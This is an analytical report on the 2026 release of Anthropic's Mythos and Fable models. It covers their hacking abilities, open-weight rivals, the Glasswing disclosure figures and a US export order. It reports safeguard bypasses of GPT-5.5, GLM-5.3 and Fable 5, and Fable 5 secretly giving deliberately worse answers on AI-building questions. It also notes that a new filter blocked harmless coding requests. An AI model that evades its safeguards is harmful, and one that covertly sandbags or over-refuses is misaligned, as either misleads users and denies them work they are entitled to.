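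OpenAI could therefore sell its general model to everyone while reserving the more permissive version for people it had vetted. In April, Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview entirely, even for uses unrelated to security. OpenAI's arrangement deprives ordinary users of much less, but it depends on safeguards that can tell a request for an attack from ordinary programming.

### Was Mythos Preview really such an advance?

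Some sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated, pointing out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well and had been released without causing a catastrophe. Others said people could already find such flaws with older or smaller models. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and came to different conclusions about building exploits and finding flaws.

Epoch AI agreed with Anthropic about exploits. It combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend (likely range 3 to 13), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (likely range 1 to 5). Although these ranges overlap, Epoch AI considered Mythos Preview much better at exploits. It thought the two models had looked alike because some testers had used the early version of Mythos Preview and because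 both models scored near the maximum on several tests.

Epoch AI was less sure about the model's ability to find flaws, because no suitable public test was still hard enough to separate the best models. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations rose to well over three times its 2025 level. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending.

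AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. This is evidence that models other than Mythos Preview could understand such flaws. It is weaker evidence that they could find them, because recognising a flaw can be much easier than picking it out of millions of lines of code. AISLE also sells a competing service, and in June it claimed that its system outperformed Mythos in several tests.

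The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, provided a better test. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl's code and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the tools his project had used before. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, and other AI tools had already scanned it, so there may have been little left for any model to find.

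Mythos Preview saved its users time. Several said it raised few false alarms, partly because it could build an exploit to confirm that a suspected flaw was real. Someone has to read every bug report, so a model with fewer false alarms can be a large practical advance even if it doesn't find many more flaws.

There is therefore some basis for saying that Anthropic exaggerated its claims about finding flaws, but very little for saying so of its claims about exploits. The length of Anthropic's lead also depends on which ability posed the main danger. If it was finding flaws, criminals may have had adequate tools before April, and the lead could have been close to zero.

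### Fable 5, the public version with safeguards

Anthropic released a public model of the same class as Mythos Preview on 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview. It sold Mythos 5 to trusted partners and a version called Fable 5 to everyone else. Anthropic applied the results of some Mythos 5 safety tests to Fable 5 "by extension", which suggests that the two had the same underlying model.

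The two versions differed mainly in their safeguards. When a user asked Fable 5 for something risky, it either refused or passed the request to a weaker model. That model was Claude Opus 4.8, according to mythos.one, a website about the Mythos models. On a test of complete simulated attacks, Opus 4.8 succeeded 16.6 percent of the time, compared with 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview and 36.7 percent for Mythos 5. A hacking request passed to Opus 4.8 would therefore go to a model that succeeded little more than half as often as Mythos Preview on that test.

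Fable 5 ended the delay for nearly every use except hacking, which was the reason Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview. Programmers and scientists got a model slightly stronger than Mythos Preview, but unrestricted hacking help was still limited to approved users. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that a US government order interrupted the public's access within days.

Anthropic also restricted Fable 5's help with building advanced AI. At release, the model gave deliberately worse answers to some questions on the subject without telling the user. *Behold Mythos!* quotes the policy analyst Dean W. Ball, who called this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic soon changed the system so that users would know when the model had refused their request or passed it on. Secret weakening would also have made independent comparisons unreliable, because testers couldn't have known whether a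 poor answer came from a safeguard or from the model's own limits.

Anthropic has kept vetted access for security work. In October 2026 it expanded the programme to three levels and moved its original Mythos Preview partners into one of them.

### Models that anyone could download

For people worried about unmonitored attackers, the important date is when an open-weight model reached the level of Mythos Preview.

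In July, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for such models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached a similar result. It found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Adding AISI's lag to 7 April would predict a matching downloadable model between early August and early November, though AISI had warned against using its figure this way.

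Open-weight models were also cheaper. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with the closed Claude models. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the next candidate to match Mythos Preview. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. But on 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, it never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.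 The best models did so on about 20. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, so the public could download a model that sometimes completed one of the simulations but wasn't close to Mythos Preview at building exploits.

Z.ai came much closer with GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August. It reported CyberGym scores of 84.5 percent for GLM-5.3 and 83.8 percent for Mythos 5, according to Baptista and Chen in Reuters. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning a flaw into an attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent.

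Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai then delayed releasing its own model's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its protections, and gave early access to selected security partners. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason for such a delay before, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but it couldn't impose these on people running their own copies. With 320 billion parameters, the model is too large for an ordinary home computer, but an organised criminal group could easily run it.

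By late September Anthropic considered Mythos Preview matched. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with comparable abilities "have now arrived". In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time and never worked against protected Claude models. In the closest comparison with Mythos Preview, reported by Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3*, GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

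Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had reasons to stress the danger of open-weight models and the value of its own head start. Fasano and colleagues also cite CAISI's assessment of 17 September, which ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. That ranking supports part of Anthropic's case but doesn't show that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview.

Other testers found a larger gap. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though still behind the leading closed ones. Epoch AI's six-to-seven-month gap was also based on GLM-5.3, as Barry explains in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. That gap, counted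 back from August, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

These results are compatible. GLM-5.3 may be nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building a single exploit but clearly worse at carrying out a multi-stage attack, much as GLM-5.2 did better on AISI's short tasks than on its long ones. By the end of August, there was probably a downloadable model that matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, but probably not one that matched it at carrying out complete attacks.

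### Three weeks or five months

The lead time depends heavily on which of these models counts as the match.

| Model | Public access from | What the public got | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Late April | Hosted model, about level with an early Mythos Preview | At most 23 |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | Hosted model of the same class, with hacking requests blocked or diverted | 63 |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July | Download, completed one simulation once in ten attempts | 111 |
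| GLM-5.3 | About 28 August | Download, close at building exploits | About 143 |

All of these figures may be too low. Some partners had already used Mythos Preview for several weeks by 7 April, so it was technically ready for release by some point in March. Counting from then would add a few weeks to each figure.

By the definition used for the earlier episodes, Mythos Preview's lead lasted about three weeks, until GPT-5.5 matched its early version. If the comparison is with the stronger version that partners had, the lead lasted 63 days, until Fable 5. But Fable 5 was a match only for uses other than hacking.

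Anthropic had restricted the model because attackers might misuse it, but how long this delayed them depended on which other models they could use. A skilled group able to defeat GPT-5.5's safeguards, as AISI's testers did, could have had similar help by the end of April. Someone who could run a downloaded model but couldn't get past a well-protected service's safeguards probably had to wait for GLM-5.3, nearly five months after the announcement. The delay therefore most held back attackers of moderate skill, who are similar to those in the "Goldilocks zone" that Shevlane and Dafoe described.

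But an attacker may not need a model as good as Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues that a weaker model running privately could transform criminal hacking, because one person could direct a team of AI agents through a whole break-in with nobody watching. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, 70 days after Anthropic's announcement. A commentary in Lawfare went further, calling keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urging governments to focus on securing their systems. The spread of GLM-5.3 supports that advice over a period of years, but it doesn't show that a delay of three weeks or five months was useless, since securing those systems takes time.

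## What software defenders gained from the Mythos Preview delay

Finding a software flaw protects users only once someone has fixed it and they have installed the fix. Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with its partners, made finding flaws much faster but did less to speed up fixing them, which depends on people. By the end of August, when a model close to Mythos Preview in capability became available to download, maintainers of open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read and reuse) had fixed about 420 of the flaws Anthropic's models had found. Companies that ran Mythos Preview on their own products probably fixed many more, but few have published figures.

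### From a suspected flaw to a finished fix

Anthropic scans open-source projects itself and publishes running totals on its coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026). A Claude model first produces a "candidate", which may be a real flaw or a mistake. One of six outside security firms engaged by Anthropic then tries to reproduce the problem, decides whether it is real and how serious, and writes a report for the project's maintainers. The maintainers design and release a fix, which users then have to install. Some reports skip the outside check, often because the maintainers asked to see everything.

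The table combines Anthropic's May and November totals with figures for about 1 September from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The last row comes from Anthropic's ledger, a separate public list of individual findings.

| Stage | 22 May | About 1 September | 2 November |
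|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 1,900 | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 4,576 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, checked or not | 1,596 | – | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | – | 3,635 |
| Fixed, by the dashboard's count | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

The 97 fixes in May were for flaws found in the open-source scan. Anthropic also announced that month that Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but those were mainly in the partners' own software, so that total is the wrong comparison for the 97 fixes. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, mixed the two counts by treating the scan's 1,596 reported flaws as part of the 10,000.

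Human checking slowed the process first. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic described itself in October as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". By November the outside firms had reviewed about one in six candidate flaws. They had confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 checked reports had reached maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates or already known to maintainers, but Anthropic acknowledges that it is holding many real flaws it hasn't had the capacity to report.

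Maintainers were the next constraint. In May several told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, a fix takes so long because someone has to understand the cause, change the code without breaking anything else, test it on different systems and agree with others on when to announce it. Many maintainers are volunteers. Maintainers had acknowledged 91 percent of Anthropic's reports in May but only 71 percent in November, which suggests that the backlog was growing.

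Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, though that average presumably covers only flaws that had already been fixed. By then, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. The share was low partly because many of the reports were recent. But by November, maintainers had still fixed only about 12 percent of all the flaws reported to them.

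Anthropic's early spending went more towards finding vulnerabilities than fixing them. In April it committed $4 million to open-source security groups and up to $100 million in free use of the model, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. In August it announced a further $35 million fund for open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). By then, downloadable models had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview.

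In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans a project's code and lets its maintainers check the results themselves. In the spring, curl's maintainers had found only one minor flaw among Mythos Preview's five reports. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had received 45 reports by early November and analysed 34. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, six were real but minor, and nine were still undecided. Curl's maintainers had to spend time on every false alarm, though other projects may get better results because curl is unusually well checked.

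There is no public figure for how many of the fixes have been installed, and Anthropic warns that a released fix may not be widely installed. A browser can update itself within days, but the Cloud Security Alliance notes that operators of industrial controls and medical devices update them over quarters or years, partly because regulators must certify changes and downtime is dangerous. Releasing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so systems that are updated slowly may be at greater risk until the fix is installed.

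### Why the counts of fixes disagree

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has been Glasswing's most persistent outside auditor. In September he counted 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's ledger, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. The two have differed from the start. In June VulnCheck found 27 fixes in the ledger, and the dashboard listed 88 published security advisories.

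The dashboard and the ledger count different things. On the dashboard, "patched upstream" means a fix appeared after Anthropic sent its report, whether or not the maintainer replied. A ledger entry starts as a hash and shows the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure window closes. This window gives maintainers time before Anthropic publishes a flaw, and it allows up to 45 days after a fix so that users can update. The ledger should therefore trail the dashboard by several weeks.

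That delay can't explain the whole gap. By 2 November, more than 45 days had passed since Anthropic counted its 421 fixes, yet the ledger showed only 217. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines "patched upstream" but not the ledger's "fixed", so outsiders can't fully reconcile the two counts. Late publication probably accounts for some of the difference. Anthropic admits in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that some serious flaws had passed its 90-day deadline without being published.

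The verdict depends heavily on whether fixes are counted from the ledger or the dashboard. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck called the results damning because Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes since September. By the dashboard's count, maintainers had fixed another 208 flaws in that time. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) found VulnCheck's numbers accurate but thought that using the ledger's count of 217 made the fix rate look worse than it was.

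Anthropic labels a finding a duplicate when it turns out to be the same bug as another of the company's own findings. The ledger listed two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November, which points to poor sorting at Anthropic. VulnCheck misread this increase too, taking it as proof that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic held them back. In November the company lowered its total of reported flaws after discovering that many reports had been duplicates, so some maintainers had presumably read about the same bug twice.

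Better evidence supports VulnCheck's underlying worry. In September Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Two months later Anthropic said different people and models were increasingly finding the same bugs, and it no longer expected a flaw to stay private for 90 days. From January 2027 it will give maintainers 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, with exceptions for software that is hard to update. A private report gives defenders an advantage only while attackers can't find the same flaw, so the thousands of flaws that maintainers hadn't yet fixed became more dangerous as other models improved.

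VulnCheck has a commercial reason to be harsh, since it sells its own vulnerability data and ended its September article by promoting its products. Cornelißen points this out, but he has a commercial interest too, as he runs a small AI-assisted service that looks for flaws in open-source software. It had reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers had fixed 80 percent of them, which he credits to checking every finding before sending it. His experience suggests that fewer, well-tested reports can produce a much higher fix rate, though nobody knows whether his method would work for thousands of reports.

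### How serious the flaws were

Claude rates the severity of each flaw before any person has looked at it. Garrity compared these ratings with the maintainers' for every flaw that had both in the ledger. Claude had rated 91.5 percent of these flaws high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3 percent that way.

The first figure overstates how often Claude calls a flaw serious, because Anthropic sends the most serious-looking reports first. In May, Claude had rated only 6,202 of its 23,019 candidates high or critical. The maintainers' lower figure is still a reason for caution about those ratings. Maintainers know their software best, including whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, although some may be reluctant to call their own mistakes critical.

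Anthropic reported a similar result from the outside firms and its own staff, who by May had assessed 1,752 of the flaws that Claude rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094, or 62 percent of those assessed, as high or critical. On either comparison, roughly four in ten of the flaws that Claude rated as serious were less serious or weren't flaws at all. Anthropic's headline figure of 10,000 serious flaws deserves similar caution, because the company didn't explain who rated the severity of its partners' findings.

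The dashboard's "true positive" rate, 94.2 percent in November, also doesn't measure how many useful new warnings the maintainers received. It covers only candidates that the outside firms reviewed, and Anthropic counts a flaw as a true positive even if the maintainers already knew about it or decided that it wasn't worth fixing. The rate does suggest that, among the reviewed candidates, the model seldom reported a bug that didn't exist.

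VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the international catalogue of vulnerabilities, about half a percent of the year's total, to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. It took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But Glasswing was meant to get flaws fixed before anyone exploited them, so a low number would also be expected if it had succeeded.

### Companies that fixed their own products

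The open-source totals exclude partners' work on their own code. Partners could move faster there because the people who received a finding usually worked for the company that had to fix it.

Mozilla is the clearest case. According to Anthropic, it found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Those 271 fixes were almost three times the number of open-source fixes on Anthropic's dashboard at the time. The internet services company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them serious. A release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual. Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before, and Microsoft expected its number of fixes to keep growing.

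These reports are good evidence that the early access led to repairs, but it's hard to tell from them how many, because most give a rate or a number of bugs found, and Anthropic chose which examples to publish. The company had a practical reason to give few details in May, when many users hadn't yet installed the fixes. In November Cornelißen pointed out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of Glasswing, because flaws that partners find and quietly fix in their own software don't appear in Anthropic's ledger.

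Anthropic also says it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) notes that this total is separate from the open-source work. A "security issue" may be a faulty setting or an old password, so the 18,000 can't be compared with the 629 open-source fixes.

Defenders also fixed many flaws with a model that was already on general sale, which complicates the case for restriction. In May Anthropic reported that customers of Claude Security, its tool for scanning and repairing code, had used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic explained that these companies were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. The weaker but widely available model may have led to more repairs in those three weeks than the restricted model had in open-source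 software since April, though the flaws may have been easier to find.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

The first months after Mythos Preview were fairly quiet. That changed in September, soon after GLM-5.3 became available for download. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

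Disclosures of new flaws also became more frequent. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical disclosures in October, which people began to call "Black October". They included one named PHP2Shell and another in GitLab, a service for developing software. A disclosure isn't an attack, and Lambert notes that developers were building fixes. But the wave shows that after six months of Glasswing, widely used software still had serious flaws for others to find.

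The timing partly supports Anthropic's original warning. If attacks increased only once criminals could run a capable model privately, restricting Mythos Preview may have postponed some of the harm. But GLM-5.2 had been available since June, criminals needed time to build tools around any new model, and some of the attackers were using closed models. The British report doesn't separate these causes.

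The rise doesn't prove that the head start failed, either. Even if the fixes made between April and August prevented a third of the attacks that would otherwise have happened that autumn, the public would still have seen a sharp increase, as it would have if they prevented none. We can't tell these cases apart from the total number of attacks without also knowing how many there would have been without the fixes.

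The finding about ordinary good practice implies that most of the attacks didn't depend on the kind of obscure flaw for which Mythos Preview was best known. Glasswing's repairs would have done little against an intruder who used a stolen password or a flaw the victim should have fixed long ago. In May Anthropic had advised organisations to install fixes faster, require a second proof of identity at login and keep detailed logs. None of that required Mythos Preview, so the warning may have helped most organisations more than the model did. It isn't clear how many acted on it.

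### Whether it was a head start

Anthropic's own verdict is favourable. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that Glasswing had let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, "giving them a head start" over attackers. That figure counts flaws found, whereas Commey's test for a real head start is finished protection. By that test, the open-source part of the programme had achieved very little when GPT-5.5 matched the early version of Mythos Preview in late April, and a modest amount by the end of August. Even the count of 421 fixes may be too high, since the dashboard includes findings from other Claude models and some from before April. The partners' own repairs are the strongest evidence of a head start, though much of this evidence consists of claims by the partners and Anthropic.

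Joshua Saxe, who has long worked in computer security, thinks such restrictions do more harm than good. In June he argued in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that attackers could already break into most networks when they chose, so they weren't short of unknown flaws; if they had been, AI should have produced a burst of successful break-ins by then. He said defenders had years of neglected work that AI might let them finish. He wanted as many defenders as possible, including students and open-source enthusiasts, to have the best models, because someone still had to build reliable defensive tools around them.

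The British finding that the autumn attacks weren't a new kind of attack supports Saxe's claim that attackers had enough flaws to work with. The rise in attacks is harder to reconcile with that claim, but Saxe had offered an explanation before it happened. In his July essay on GLM-5.2, he warned that criminals could use private AI agents to do much of the labour of a break-in, which is close to what the British centre later described.

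His argument also weakens the case for giving everyone Mythos Preview, because the model excels at finding unknown flaws, which he doesn't consider the main problem. Open-source maintainers already couldn't keep up with the flaws that Anthropic's models had found. Wider access would have helped companies able to repair their own code, as the Claude Security figures suggest, but it would also have sent more reports to the same overworked volunteers.

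In early October Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. He thought a leak would have led to more attacks but no sudden jump in danger, and pointed out that little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. By 30 October he still largely held this view but was "nervous about it", and admitted he wasn't a security expert. He regretted the word "fine", by which he had meant an expensive, turbulent period that the industry would get through. He also gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted instability but not disaster.

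GLM-5.3 is an imperfect test of Lambert's claim about April. By the time its weights came out, Mozilla and other companies had spent months repairing their products, and banks and governments had heard the warning. A leak in April would have given attackers the same ability before any of that happened. Lambert was also comparing the restriction with the most extreme alternative. A more realistic alternative was for Anthropic to sell Mythos Preview as a hosted service with whatever safeguards it had, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. The harm would then have depended on how well those safeguards worked. In May Anthropic thought no company's safeguards, including its own, were strong enough yet.

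### What evidence could settle it

Researchers could fairly easily produce some of the missing evidence by having GLM-5.3 search for flaws in the versions of programs that predate Glasswing's repairs. If it found and exploited many of the flaws that maintainers have since fixed, those repairs removed real opportunities for attackers. Giving older models the same task and budget would help show whether defenders needed Mythos Preview to find the flaws. Axios reported in June that researchers could already find many of them without models like it.

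Anthropic and its partners would have to supply the remaining data. For each fixed flaw, outsiders need the date it was discovered, the date it was fixed, and the share of users who had installed the fix by late April and by the end of August. The ledger includes some of these dates for open-source software but no installation data. Partners could publish totals for their own products without revealing details that would help an attacker.

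Evidence about the attacks is the hardest to collect. Investigators would have to record which flaw an intruder used, if any, and whether a fix from Glasswing would have stopped the attack. They could then compare organisations that had installed the fixes with similar ones that hadn't. This comparison could still mislead, because an organisation that installs fixes promptly probably has better security in other ways too.

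## Who was left out, and what they could fairly object to

Most people with software to defend in 2026 could not use Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published that June, estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced hacking tools to protect themselves. At the time, Anthropic was extending the model to about 200 organisations, or at most one for every thousand expected to need such tools.

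Developers have given out early access by invitation, by application, through personal contacts and by country. Anthropic chose its first Mythos Preview partners itself, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2 and Voice Engine. Rowan Zellers took requests for the largest Grover model by email, but he looked up the names of people who asked, which favoured those with a public profile. The Brown students who copied GPT-2 got computing power from Google through a personal contact. Sora's first release left out subscribers in most of Europe.

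Inviting people is quick, and the developer can choose those it already trusts. But people who aren't invited can't tell whether the developer thought them risky or unimportant, or had never heard of them. People who apply at least get a decision, which they can question if the criteria are public.

### How Anthropic chose its partners

Anthropic named eleven outside partners on 7 April. Nine were technology or security companies: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. All eleven are headquartered in the United States. More than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model, but Anthropic's announcement didn't name them. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate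 scheme.

*Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (Azhar, Dastin and Rosemain, 2026) reported that by 21 April several large American banks had access to Mythos, while European and British banks were waiting for it. One source thought European banks might get the model within days. Three weeks later, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported that they still couldn't use it. The European Commission had also failed to get access after four or five meetings with Anthropic. Meanwhile, OpenAI was offering European authorities and businesses its own restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

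India was in a similar position. ThePrint's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos* notes that no Indian bank, government agency or technology company was in the first group. Outlook Business's *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic's Mythos Despite Security Concerns* reports that Nasscom, an Indian industry body, wrote to Anthropic asking it to include Indian firms.

Small American banks had trouble being heard too. ICBA, which represents community banks, set up a task force and advisory group of nearly 100 bankers from 39 states and raised their concerns with Glasswing members, the Treasury and the White House. Large banks could raise theirs more directly. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), complained that the Treasury had done no more than meet the heads of big banks and ask Anthropic for access to the model.

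The White House also had a say in who got access. When Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organisations in late April, the White House objected. AFP's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials had security concerns and feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more companies without hindering the government's own use. Anthropic denied a shortage, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The security concern had some basis, since Anthropic was investigating a report that week that a small group from a private online forum had got into the model.

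Anthropic announced a larger expansion on 2 June, to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. It brought in more suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. 9to5Mac (2026) cites a report that Samsung and NATO were among the new organisations. The Free Press Journal lists 14 countries outside the United States, including India, Japan, South Korea, Australia and several in Europe. None of the 14 is in Africa or Latin America, though the list may be incomplete.

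Governments negotiated some of these places. In remarks published by Japan's Financial Services Agency (2026), the minister responsible said Japan had agreed with the US Treasury that it would take part. The Treasury secretary had told her three weeks earlier that access would take about two weeks. A Japanese bank's chance of getting the model therefore depended partly on its government's relations with Washington.

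Anthropic said it looked for organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, and small organisations benefit when their software suppliers fix their products. But a small bank or town hospital could not meet that test, and fixes made by others would not repair programs it had written for itself.

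### The export order of 12 June

On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. The order covered even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic didn't comply. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

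Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic partner, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their method led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

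Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but many outside security experts also thought the finding was minor. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

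The legal basis was doubtful too. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the department had never before applied export controls to an AI model itself. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in specified countries, yet he applied it to foreigners from all countries. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

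Some organisations lost less than others. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco could still use the older Mythos Preview. But *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (MLex, 2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed on 1 July that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, still had no working access despite an invitation from Anthropic.

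Two days after the order, a group of security experts led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to withdraw it. More than 40 people had signed by that evening, and SC Media later counted 126 signatures. The signatories included security chiefs, researchers and the chief executive of VulnCheck, the firm that later criticised Glasswing's results. They argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the order took useful tools from defenders. They wanted regulators to consult industry and academics and make rules democratically. According to Defense One (2026), they also asked for transparent enforcement that gave companies time to fix a problem.

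Stamos himself told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a complete, automated attack. The letter's claim that other models were just as good was therefore much stronger for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5. Zack Korman, who co-founded a security start-up, found the letter contradictory. He also noted that even if the government gave way, most defenders still could not use Mythos's hacking abilities, because Glasswing excluded them.

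Lutnick made an exception on 26 June. It let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The institutions included many of the country's largest companies, according to Dey and Shepardson's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exception didn't cover Fable 5. The government lifted the whole order on 30 June, after 18 days, and the public could use Fable 5 again from 1 July.

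| Date in 2026 | What changed | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview | Eleven named partners and over 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic expanded Glasswing | About 200 organisations, once the new ones met its security requirements |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public (Fable 5) and some Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) |
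| 12 June | Export order | No customers for either new model; some partners kept Mythos Preview |
| 26 June | Exception for Mythos 5 | More than 100 American institutions |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 | The public again; foreign partners still waited for Mythos 5 |

Anthropic also added a filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also stopped more harmless coding requests, so ordinary programmers bore part of the burden of the settlement. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

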